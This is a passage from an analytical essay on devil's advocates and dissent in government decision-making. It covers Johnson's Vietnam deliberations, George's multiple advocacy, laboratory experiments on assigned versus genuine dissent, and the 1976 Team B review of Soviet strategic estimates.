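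There is reason to doubt, though, that the label did the damage. In April 1965, after Ball argued against sending more troops, Johnson asked him for a memorandum on a settlement by the end of that afternoon, then agreed that Ball should develop a plan with Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State. They worked on it for two weeks, and it failed when the American embassy in Saigon refused to press it on the South Vietnamese. Johnson would probably not have gone that far if he had only been humouring Ball. Dissenters without the label did no better. Ball remembered that when Clark Clifford, a confidant of Johnson's with a reputation as a hard-liner, warned in mid-1965 that the war would destroy the administration, the others present were embarrassed and hardly discussed it. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey opposed bombing North Vietnam in February 1965 and, by one account that George cites, Johnson's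 White House shut him out of its inner councils for months. Ball at least remained part of the discussions, and Thomson conceded that things might have got worse faster without him.

Johnson did listen in March 1968, after the Communists' Tet offensive, when the elder statesmen met again. This time government officials gave them frank and very pessimistic briefings, and many changed their minds. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's former national security adviser, told the president that he now agreed with George Ball, something he had never expected to say. Ball thought Acheson's change of heart shook Johnson most, because Acheson had been fairly hawkish until then. A president can learn something from a convert's opinion that he can't learn from a habitual dissenter's. But the conversions can't fully explain why Johnson listened, since Tet had also changed the facts and Ball was a pleased participant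 recalling events three years later.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford, found Thomson's account of Vietnam "sobering" and doubted that devil's advocates could do much. His alternative, multiple advocacy, starts from the disagreements that already exist in large governments. Departments have different goals and information, and officials usually settle their differences by bargaining or keep them from the president. George wanted the president to turn these conflicts into an orderly debate among people who really held the competing views.

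George made three demands on the chief executive. Each policy option worth considering must have an advocate. The executive must make up for differences in the resources advocates need. And somebody must watch for breakdowns in the process and correct them before they affect the choice. He identified nine kinds of breakdown from past American decisions about commitments, interventions and escalation. He admitted that these were a special class of decisions and that the theory needed a broader base.

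The president's national security adviser would watch over the process as its "custodian-manager". Multiple advocacy depends heavily on this person's neutrality, so George listed four other jobs the manager should not take on: advising the president on policy, defending existing policy in public, protecting the president's political power, and carrying out decisions. An adviser who favours one option has a reason to deny the others time and information, and one who speaks for current policy will not be eager to have it challenged.

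One attraction of such a system is that it can raise a question that no department wants to bring up. Within the American government only the Army, and mainly one branch of it, wanted biological weapons, yet neither the Secretary of Defense nor the Secretary of State would accept the political consequences of recommending that the country give them up. George cites the political scientist I. M. Destler's judgment that President Nixon renounced the weapons in good part because the White House's system of commissioned studies put the question in front of him. Insiders in this case needed someone with authority to ask for their dissent, rather than the cover of an assigned role.

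The usual example of open debate is Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to send ground troops to Vietnam. Pfiffner (2005), in *Presidential Decision Making*, contrasts it with Johnson's decision to escalate in 1965. Eisenhower wanted the responsible officials to argue in front of him, while John McCone, Johnson's first CIA director, recorded in a memorandum that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion". But George noted that in 1954 the quality of information was remarkably poor throughout the government. The debate was vigorous, but none of the participants had an adequate analytical basis for their arguments. The one thorough study, by the Army's chief of staff, seems to have arrived formally only after Eisenhower had decided. Eisenhower may have reached a good decision because he was cautious about a land war in Asia, and the debate may have added little.

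### When the advocates are unequal

In *Multiple Advocacy*, a reply published with George's article, Destler (1972) doubted that the manager could do the job. He objected that George had defined the role carefully but paid very little attention to where its holder would get the leverage to play it. George had pointed to Robert Cutler, the organiser of Solarium, as an assistant with a well-defined and limited role, but Cutler seemed to Destler to have had far less influence than George's manager would need.

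The objection is serious because the obvious source of leverage is the president's confidence, which officials tend to win by giving advice the president values. Giving plenty of advice ends an adviser's neutrality, but giving none may leave the adviser without enough influence to make a Cabinet secretary share a document. Kissinger, who held the post when George wrote, had told a journalist in 1970 that he spent considerable time making sure officials carried out the president's orders, which is one of the four jobs George wanted to keep separate. Pfiffner describes a looser version, in which the manager may offer an opinion if it does not unfairly undercut anyone else's. He adds that staff who stop trusting the manager to report their views fairly will find private routes to the president.

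Even a neutral manager could not make the advocates equal. George required, in Betts's summary, no major imbalance in power, influence, competence, information, analytic resources or bargaining skill. A president can give the weaker side more staff and include it in meetings, but it is much harder to give it influence and skill. Officials also have more influence when they are responsible for carrying out a policy or have allies in Congress or the press. In a passage Destler quotes, Theodore Sorensen, one of Kennedy's closest aides, explained that a president choosing between pieces of advice is also choosing between advisers. Sorensen added that the president will listen more to the person who must carry out the decision than to a bystander, and will be slow to overrule a Cabinet officer whose pride is involved. On Vietnam, Ball was arguing against officials who ran the war.

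Betts pointed out that equalising the advocates would strengthen mistaken arguments as well as sound ones, and that a leader who is not an expert has difficulty judging between experts who disagree. This may be the deepest problem with multiple advocacy. Unequal influence is sometimes unfair, but it also reflects who has been right before and who has studied the subject. A manager who removes all of it leaves the president with two well-argued cases and fewer clues about which to believe.

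Another objection, from the political scientist David Mitchell, is that multiple advocacy expects presidents to adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think. Johnson, for example, would not have adapted. Mintz and Wayne, who coined the word "polythink" for excessive disagreement, argue in the *Preface for The Polythink Syndrome* that presidential advisers are often divided, and that a government can become paralysed when each pushes for a preferred policy. George recognised that crises also strain the system, just when balanced debate matters most.

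Thirty years after proposing multiple advocacy, George reviewed the research with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (George and Stern, 2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped governments uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied them too unevenly for the system as a whole to be easily evaluated. They were more favorable to devil's advocates than George had been in 1972, and found them "of some help" against conformity despite serious difficulties in practice. Because George was judging his own idea, the admission that it was hard to evaluate probably deserves more weight than the praise.

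Multiple advocacy also has trouble with the kind of failure that prompted Colby's request, because it needs somebody who holds the neglected view. In their joint watch report of 4 October 1973, two days before the war, the American agencies called major hostilities unlikely. A debate among people who agreed with that report would have produced the same answer. George allowed executives to bring in outside advocates when the organisation lacked them, but an outsider who sincerely expected war might have been hard to find in two days. Without one, the executive would have had to tell someone to argue that war was likely.

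## Whether assigned dissent improves group decisions: the experiments

George Ball argued against the Vietnam War for years, but nobody can rerun President Johnson's meetings without him to see what difference he made. Experimenters, however, can give the same problem to dozens of groups, put a dissenter in some of them and compare the results. In these experiments, groups with a devil's advocate usually do somewhat better than groups that hold an ordinary discussion, but groups with a member who really disagrees usually do better still.

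### Structured argument and ordinary discussion

The management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published one of the best-known comparisons in 1986. Groups of business students read a case about a company and had to agree on recommendations and the assumptions behind them. In the devil's-advocate groups, half the members drew up a plan and the other half criticised it. In the dialectical-inquiry groups, half drew up a plan and the other half answered with a rival plan. The remaining groups talked until they reached a consensus.

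Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their group, more eager to keep working with it and more willing to accept its decision.

Part of the gain seems to come from making better use of able members. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with that of its own members. Groups that argued did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, ran the comparison over time with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic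 planning, and found that the techniques worked better as groups got used to them. This gives mild support to the case for a permanent office.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of research on devil's advocates found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

Much of this research tested individuals, who read a critique alone and then made a judgment. Even in the group experiments, everyone usually had the same information. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, point out that the benefit may therefore have little to do with groups, because having to look at a problem from two sides may simply help each person use what they already know. The procedures also structure the discussion, and a group might do as well with a structured discussion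 and no dissenter.

Some of the early results are doubtful for another reason. Many researchers used a task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several unreliable clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of the material affected the results, and questioned whether such experiments had tested the two techniques properly.

### When listeners know that the dissent is assigned

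Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she and three graduate students began testing one in 1998. She describes the work in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated only by computer. They considered a personal injury case, and each chose one of eight levels of compensation for pain and suffering, the highest of which was over $525,000. Everyone chose less than $150,000.

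Each participant then read what the other three had supposedly written, all of which the researchers had programmed. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. In some groups the third agreed as well, and in others the third argued for a high award. Participants facing this dissenter all read the same arguments, but learned either that these were the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

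Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position. Psychologists call this bolstering, which means responding to a challenge by finding more reasons for what one already believes.

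Bolstering would be a serious problem for an intelligence service. In the invented case of the neighbour's autumn exercise, the analysts had merely assumed that the neighbour would not start a war it would lose. After an hour with a devil's advocate, they might come up with three new arguments for that assumption and tell the minister they had tested it.

The experiment did not show that the genuine dissenter led to better decisions, because there is no correct award for pain and suffering to compare them with. Balanced thinking may or may not produce better judgment. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) criticize research on dissent in general for the same reason, since much of it measures how groups think without checking what they decide.

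Listeners in the first experiment also had to guess what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, varied what listeners knew about this. Their groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice and typed from the same script every time. In one version, the dissenter simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. Listeners knew that the advocate privately agreed with the majority in one of these versions, knew that the advocate believed the arguments in another, and knew nothing about the advocate's opinion in the third.

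The most informative comparison is between the genuine dissenter and the advocate who believed the arguments. Both held the same view, everyone knew it, and both typed the same words, so the only difference was that the advocate had been asked to argue by the experimenter. When participants then listed as many solutions to the problem as they could, those who had faced the genuine dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the three advocates. What participants knew of an advocate's real opinion made no significant difference.

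The advocate who believed the arguments is the closest laboratory equivalent of George Ball. Nemeth's result supports James Thomson's view of Ball, that the label of devil's advocate can weaken an argument even when listeners know the speaker means it. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows none of a real dissenter's courage, and that people engage less with someone they cannot hope to persuade.

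Failing to find a difference between three kinds of advocate is weaker evidence than finding one, so the experiment does not establish that an advocate's sincerity never matters. The script also limits how far the results apply to real offices. It was needed for a clean comparison, but it prevented the advocates from doing the most useful part of the job, finding something in the file that others have missed, which is useful whether or not the advocate is sincere.

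### Groups that already disagree

German psychologists compared the two kinds of dissent in live discussions and judged devil's advocates less harshly. They studied groups that had begun to favour an option. Such groups tend to look for information that supports their choice, and so fail to discover when it is wrong.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations into three-person groups. In some groups all the members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to prevent a one-sided search for information, apparently in large part because it affected how confident the groups were.

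In *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, a review of their experiments, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that assigned dissent reduces the bias, though less than genuine dissent does. They also found that the bias grows when members agree and are committed and confident, when the leader is directive, and when the group has to justify a decision that events may prove wrong. An intelligence service that has been telling a minister for months that there will be no war meets most of these conditions, so its view would probably be harder to change than those of the laboratory groups.

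Another experiment suggests a devil's advocate may work best in groups that already have some disagreement. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing course of action. Participants first decided individually how to divide money between two alternatives. The researchers then put them into groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in groups with both disagreement and a devil's advocate.

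This fits the argument that an assigned critic protects people who have doubts. If one member already dislikes the investment, an advocate's criticism makes it easier for that member to object. But it also suggests that an advocate would help less in the case that worried William Colby after October 1973, in which nearly everyone agrees and the advocate has nobody to encourage. The result comes from one experiment, and giving up on a losing course is not always right. Greitemeyer and his co-authors discuss whether the groups that did so acted rationally.

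### Facts that nobody has put together

One government agency may have an intercepted message and another a photograph, and neither item means much without the other. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested how well groups combine such scattered information, using a problem now called a hidden profile. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts known to individual members.

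In the version that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used, a committee of three chooses a pilot for an airline's long-distance flights. There are four candidates, each with ten good or bad points, such as being able to concentrate for long periods or having a reputation as a know-it-all. Candidate C is the best. Candidates A, B and D are equally poor, so A can stand for all three:

| | Candidate A | Candidate C |
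|---|---|---|
| Points that all three members know | 4 good | 1 good, 3 bad |
| Further points that each member alone knows | 2 bad | 2 good |
| What each member sees | 4 good, 2 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| What the three know together | 4 good, 6 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Each member sensibly prefers A to C, but each knows a different pair of A's faults and a different pair of C's strengths. If they pool this information, C comes out ahead of A. In trials of the material, 62 of 71 students who saw all the information chose C, compared with 9 of 83 who saw only one member's share.

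Groups are bad at pooling information that is divided among their members. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83 per cent of groups found the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did when the facts were divided among members (the hidden-profile conditions). Groups often compare preferences and settle on the most popular option without examining the evidence. When they do discuss evidence, members mostly mention facts that everyone already knows, since more people can bring them up, and facts that support their own choice.

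Stasser and Titus expected groups with divided opinions to do better, but only 12 per cent of the groups meant to disagree succeeded, against 24 per cent of those meant to agree. They had tried to create disagreement by giving members different facts, but members did not always draw the intended conclusions. By a later count, at most 15 of the 57 groups held the intended mix of opinions.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking people for their opinions first. Students spent 25 minutes studying and memorising their information, wrote down their choice and then handed everything back. The researchers then built groups that agreed or disagreed, telling them that one candidate was clearly the best and that their decision had to be unanimous. The 135 groups they analysed did as follows:

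| Opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts, so there was no hidden profile | 19 | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that a dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. Twelve groups chose the best candidate although none of their members had preferred that person at the start. Groups with some disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. The groups that disagreed therefore brought out more of the facts about Candidate C. One group that agreed made its decision without mentioning any facts about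 the candidates.

The effect of wrong dissent is fairly small, however. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent is only just statistically significant, and about three-quarters of the groups with wrong dissenters still failed. A member who favoured the right candidate raised the success rate by another 36 percentage points. Such members had no more information than the others and could not have proved their case alone, but by defending Candidate C they kept the group discussing C until the others shared their facts. An organisation that wants critics only to make people think, and doesn't mind whether they are right, gives up the larger of the two benefits.

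### Assigned advocates with scattered facts

All the disagreement in the pilot experiment was genuine. Greitemeyer and colleagues tried to produce the same benefit by assigning disagreement, with 84 students in 28 groups of three. Each group made four decisions, such as which flat to rent or whom to appoint to a professorship, with three options each time. The first three decisions were hidden profiles. In half of the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, whatever they thought of it, and the members then swapped until everyone had argued for all three. They then had four minutes to discuss freely and decide. The other groups discussed the options without assigned positions.

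Groups with assigned advocates mentioned 60 per cent of the facts, compared with 53 per cent in the other groups. They also became better with practice at bringing out facts that only one member knew.

Their decisions were no better. Across both kinds of group, only 7 per cent of decisions on the hidden profiles were correct, while guessing would have got a third right. In 81 cases most or all members favoured the same option beforehand, and the group chose that option in 74 of them. No group found the right answer unless at least one member had favoured it from the start. Members seem to have recited the facts as their roles required and then voted for the option they already preferred.

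With 14 groups of each kind, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decisions, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the advocates. In other hidden-profile research, groups that share more information do tend to make better decisions. Nicholson and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 years of studies that found a large correlation (0.56) between pooling members' unique information and decision quality.

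Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that an assigned dissenter improved decisions when the facts were scattered among group members. They used Stasser's murder mystery, in which groups must combine clues to clear the innocent suspects and identify the culprit. In some groups, one member played devil's advocate. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, explains that the researchers asked this person to question assumptions, probe the others' thinking and encourage them to think differently. Groups with an advocate did better than groups without one, but they also had more personal friction, which the researchers thought might make a good decision harder to carry out.

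The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Waddell's advocates asked questions, whereas Greitemeyer's made speeches for fixed positions, and a question about who was where at nine o'clock is more likely to draw out a forgotten clue. Members can also check the reasoning in a murder mystery once they have the clues, while judging a flat requires weighing its merits. Waddell and colleagues warn that their effect may shrink when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer. Nobody observed what their advocates did, so it is hard to tell which part of the instructions helped. Roberto says that in his other research advocates did better by getting people to explore new options than by criticizing existing ones.

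A smaller piece of evidence agrees with the murder mystery result. The student thesis *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* (2018) reports on 148 people who worked in groups of four on a survival problem called Lost at Sea. Groups with an assigned devil's advocate produced more accurate answers but felt less cohesive, though their trust in one another did not change significantly. The thesis concludes that devil's advocates may suit one-off meetings better than lasting relationships. That would be a drawback for strategic advice, most of which comes from people who have to keep working together.

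### From the laboratory to strategic judgment

The experiments give modest support to appointing a devil's advocate when the alternative is an unchallenged consensus. They give more support to finding someone who actually disagrees, especially someone with a fair chance of being right. Laboratories differ from governments in several ways, so it is risky to expect effects of the same size in a government.

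The most important limitation of these experiments is that a hidden profile is built to make the group's first opinion wrong, so anything that unsettles the group can only help. In practice, prevailing assessments are often right, and a critic who unsettles a correct one does harm, as Richard Betts warned. Greitemeyer and his colleagues made a rare check for such harm. In their fourth decision, the shared facts pointed to the right answer, and 89 per cent of groups found it, with no sign that the assigned advocates had led people astray. The result is reassuring, but it is a weak test because it covered only 28 groups.

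The 2006 groups also knew that everything they had read was true and that one option was clearly the best. An intelligence service has to allow for the possibility that a neighbour has planted false reports, or that the neighbour's leaders have not yet decided what to do. Pooling all the reports does not solve either problem. Colby and Kissinger both blamed the failure of October 1973 more on interpretation than on scattered information. The older management experiments, in which everyone studied the same case, may be a better guide to failures of interpretation.

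Participants also had little to lose. They had held their opinions for less than an hour, whereas analysts may have defended theirs in print for years. They had no careers to protect, so the experiments barely test whether an assigned role protects dissenters. Nemeth's genuine dissenter was scripted and so could not lose courage. An organisation that can choose between a genuine dissenter and an appointed one should choose the genuine one, but often the only alternative to an appointed dissenter is silence. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is useless if nobody expresses it.

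People may also feel uncomfortable criticizing others even when they are assigned to do it. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 experiment in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their own sense of belonging.

Outside the laboratory, even genuine dissent has a mixed record. Rice Business reports on research that pooled data on real firms and linked disagreement over strategy among senior managers to worse decisions and performance, partly because it damaged their relationships. Firms in trouble may argue more, so the disagreement could be a result of poor performance as well as a cause. But De Dreu and Weingart also conclude that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict intensifies. Research on 120 student teams in India and 41 teams at a Dutch financial company, described by Stanford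 GSB (2015), indicates that the arrangement of a conflict may matter as much as the amount.

Some of Irving Janis's other recommendations may bring part of the benefit with less effort. In research reviewed by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups solved hidden profiles more often when they had a norm of critical discussion. When the leader's own information pointed to the wrong option, groups also made better decisions if the leader invited participation than if the leader was directive. Both measures depend on someone in the group having a different fact or opinion to offer.

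There is less research on intelligence analysis itself. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed the evidence on twelve techniques that American analysts use, starting from a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. Coulthart found moderate to strong support for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. His own experiment, with 21 graduate students of intelligence, supported two of his other conclusions but not the one about conflict. The evidence for red teams is weaker still. Collins's *Improving deliberation* finds some evidence that they help in mock trials and war games, but little that they improve group decisions in general.

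American intelligence agencies could run better tests than any university, since they have working analysts, real files and a record of what happened afterwards. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that the agencies strongly promoted these techniques but had made little effort to learn whether they improved analysts' work. It recommended controlled experiments, among other methods, to find out.

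## Who picks the critics and sets their question: Team B in 1976

American intelligence ran something close to such a test in 1976, with working analysts and real files. Three panels of outsiders, known as Team B, wrote their own reports on the Soviet nuclear threat. They received the same secret evidence as Team A, the government analysts drafting that year's official estimate. Soviet documents and interviews with Soviet officers have since settled many of the two teams' disagreements. The usual charge against Team B is capture, meaning that people who already thought the agencies too complacent helped choose its members and framed its question.

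### The board asks twice

The estimate at issue, NIE 11-3/8, was the agencies' yearly judgment of Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed the agencies' work, believed these estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, asked President Ford to authorise a competitive analysis. The best guide to what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

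William Colby, still Director of Central Intelligence, had asked for an "automatic challenge" to consensus two years earlier, but he did not want this one. With the unanimous support of the agency heads, he proposed that the board examine the estimate then in preparation before deciding what to do. The board found weaknesses in the estimate, and in April 1976 it repeated its request through a committee of three members, the businessman Robert Galvin and the physicists Edward Teller and John Foster. George H. W. Bush, who had by then succeeded Colby, agreed. Bush's representatives ran the exercise, but board members helped form the panels and took an active part in choosing who sat on them.

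Two panels dealt with technical questions, one with the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other with Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. The third dealt with Soviet objectives, and most later arguments about "Team B" concern this panel alone. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it. Its members included Daniel Graham, the general who had worked on Colby's devil's-advocate scheme and had since retired. Its advisers included Paul Nitze, whom Eisenhower had passed over for Project Solarium, and Paul Wolfowitz, who would be Deputy Secretary of Defense when a Pentagon group re-examined the intelligence on Iraq in 2002.

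The panel on objectives first met on 18 August 1976. *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (CIA, 1976), the minutes, records Pipes's remark that the board had given the team no fixed mandate and that this was perhaps just as well. The members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". At the same meeting they agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, for example that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. A week later Pipes told them to see whether the data on Soviet weapons allowed a different estimate of the threat and, if so, to argue for it as strongly as possible. They were also to criticise the agencies' methods. His timetable listed Teller and Foster, who had helped to commission the exercise, as possible readers of the draft.

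Teams A and B worked mostly apart. Once the panels had drafts, the two sides met formally three times. The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions but little on the broader issues of Soviet objectives. It partly blamed the agencies, which had sent fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents.

On 2 December Pipes read out a memorandum refusing to declassify Team B's report. He said he would press the board to circulate the report as widely as possible, and suggested that panel members might otherwise publish unclassified articles on the subject. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. On 26 December the *New York Times* ran a story about the exercise. Bush and the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne, had both forbidden leaks, and the Senate committee could not establish who was responsible. The committee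 did reject a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

### A question that favoured one answer

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) opens with the panel's mandate. Members were to examine the data behind the estimate independently and determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the analysts who wrote it believed. If so, they were to explain what had made the estimates unsatisfactory.

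The mandate did not require the panel to judge whether anyone could make a good case that Soviet aims were less ambitious, or which of the two cases was better. "A good case" is a low standard when the evidence is ambiguous. In the invented example of the neighbour's autumn exercise, a capable team could make a good case for an attack every year, and the evidence about Soviet intentions was at least as ambiguous. A panel of able people would probably have answered yes whatever the Soviet leaders wanted, so Bush, like anyone listening to a devil's advocate, could learn from its arguments but not from its conclusion.

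The choice of members had the same effect. The panel acknowledged that its members were "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did, but said they had tried hard to be objective. The members sometimes disagreed. At the meeting of 8 September, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. General John Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war, and wanted forces so strong that the United States would hesitate to use nuclear weapons in defence of territory. Both views were more alarming than the official one, so their disagreement could not move the panel closer to it.

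Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later defended the selection. He argued that if the purpose was to discover why past estimates had misled their readers, it made sense to pick people who disagreed with those estimates. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that had turned out not to exist. This is a reasonable defence of appointing an advocate. The organisers had chosen experts who already thought the threat was greater than estimated and asked them to show that this was arguable. But the government called the exercise competitive analysis, and readers who took the name at face value would have supposed that independent experts had weighed the evidence and reached that conclusion.

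### What Pipes's panel argued

The panel mainly accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as American leaders would in their place. Team B traced this to how the agencies collected intelligence. Satellites and listening posts provided plenty of "hard" data on what weapons the Soviets had, but very little on what the weapons were for. Interpreting the data required some view of the weapons' purpose, so analysts who did not openly study Soviet purposes assumed American ones without noticing.

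The panel added that Americans tended to think of peace as normal and war as an aberration, and that until recently they had faced no strategic threat to their territory. They regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and so thought nuclear weapons were useful only to deter. According to the panel, the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders thought the same, and would stop building weapons once they had enough to deter an attack and gladly spend the money on their civilian economy instead.

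Pipes and his colleagues thought Soviet military doctrine contradicted all this. They said it followed the Prussian theorist Clausewitz in treating war, including nuclear war, as an instrument of politics. They also said Soviet leaders judged their position by the "correlation of forces", which included economic capacity, political power and morale as well as weapons. The panel thought analysts should take statements to internal audiences seriously, because Communist rulers who seriously misled their own officials would disorganise their administration. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It attributed Soviet caution so far to weakness and expected that caution to fade as the balance shifted in Moscow's favour, with a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

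Team B's argument about hard data is the strongest part of its report, and the agencies' own staff largely accepted it. Their draft evaluation, the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (February 1977), reviewed the estimates back to 1960 and upheld the charge of mirror-imaging in several cases. Analysts had expected the Soviets to be satisfied with rough parity in missiles, although Soviet writings available at the time suggested they wanted more. Few experts had time to study such writings, and the State Department and National Security Council staff had shown no interest in the agencies' views on Soviet policy. The evaluators also agreed that the agencies rarely considered Soviet weapons programmes as a whole. About half the comparisons of American and Soviet strength that they checked lacked adequate analysis.

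They were much less impressed by the panel's alternative to the estimates, which was "asserted, not documented", with few references to support it. They also doubted the panel's suggestion that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to suit American policy. The analysts' careful but mistaken reasoning about existing missile programmes could explain the low forecasts of the 1960s.

Not all of the evaluators' colleagues agreed with them. In a reply that the CIA filed under the same title, a senior official wrote that he would have signed the panel's report. He had written most of the Air Force dissents that the report praised. He conceded that the report lacked documentation, perhaps for lack of time, and proposed a full scholarly study of Soviet grand strategy that would spell out the competing interpretations. His reply supports the Senate committee's complaint that the exercise cast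 the agencies as "doves" although their staff held a wide range of views.

The panel's reading of doctrine is weaker than its criticism of the estimates. Armed forces normally plan to win, so military writings about victory are poor evidence that political leaders expect it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) points out that American nuclear war plans included an option to strike first if an attack seemed imminent. A Soviet panel that read those plans as Pipes read Soviet doctrine could have made a good case that the United States was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet officers reasoned somewhat like this when they saw that American missile silos stood close together with little protection, and inferred that the missiles were meant to be fired first.

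Also, if the panel reads bold actions as a sign of aggressive aims and cautious ones as a sign only that the time is not yet right, no Soviet behaviour in the short run could count against its theory.

### Checking the claims

Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA estimates analyst who later worked on arms-control negotiations, compared Team B's claims with what happened. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, he concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that its specific corrections always exaggerated the danger. Team B had attacked both of his former professions, so he was hardly a neutral judge, but many of his points are simple counts of weapons.

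In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, checked the missile figures against papers kept by the Soviet defence official Vitalii Kataev. The best evidence on Soviet intentions is a Pentagon contractor's 1995 study, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. Burr and Savranskaya published and summarised it.

| Question | Official estimates, about 1975–76 | Team B, 1976 | Later evidence |
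|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new multiple-warhead missiles | Half the warheads land within about 470 metres of the target, at best | Probably better than the estimates | 650 to 700 metres |
| Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets in Europe and China | Able to attack the United States, with perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 by 1984, trained and deployed for nearer targets |
| Finding American missile submarines | Little prospect of success for ten years | Success possible, and some new detection systems perhaps already in use | The threat did not arise |
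| Lasers and particle beams against missiles | Less advanced than Team B thought | An effort whose size was "difficult to overestimate" | An overestimate, in Garthoff's judgment |
| Civil defence | Long treated as ineffective, though the 1976 estimate took it more seriously | On course to keep losses acceptable; the Soviet goal was under 10 million casualties | By CIA calculations published in 1980, 40 million immediate casualties with full shelter and evacuation, and about 120 million with little preparation |
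| Intentions | At least parity, and an advantage if possible | Superiority, and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war | Leaders thought nuclear war unwinnable, but did want more land-based missiles than the United States |

Several of Team B's errors came from treating missing evidence as a sign of danger. It noted that the Soviets had spent heavily on new ways to detect submarines and wrote that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that they might have deployed one that the Americans had not noticed. The simpler explanation, that the research had not worked, turned out to be better. But Team B had a fair point about wording, because the agencies firmly forecast ten years without Soviet success, which was unusually confident given how little they admitted knowing about the research.

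The Backfire paper reads more like the lawyer's brief that members had agreed on. It listed good evidence that the Soviets intended the bomber for targets near their borders: they had few tanker aircraft, had practised little aerial refuelling, flew the bomber on short missions and based it in the wrong places for attacks on America. It then argued that the aircraft had refuelling probes and could reach the United States if the Soviets chose to use it that way. This was a legitimate warning about the bomber's capability but weak evidence of Soviet plans.

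### The accuracy panel moved the estimate the wrong way

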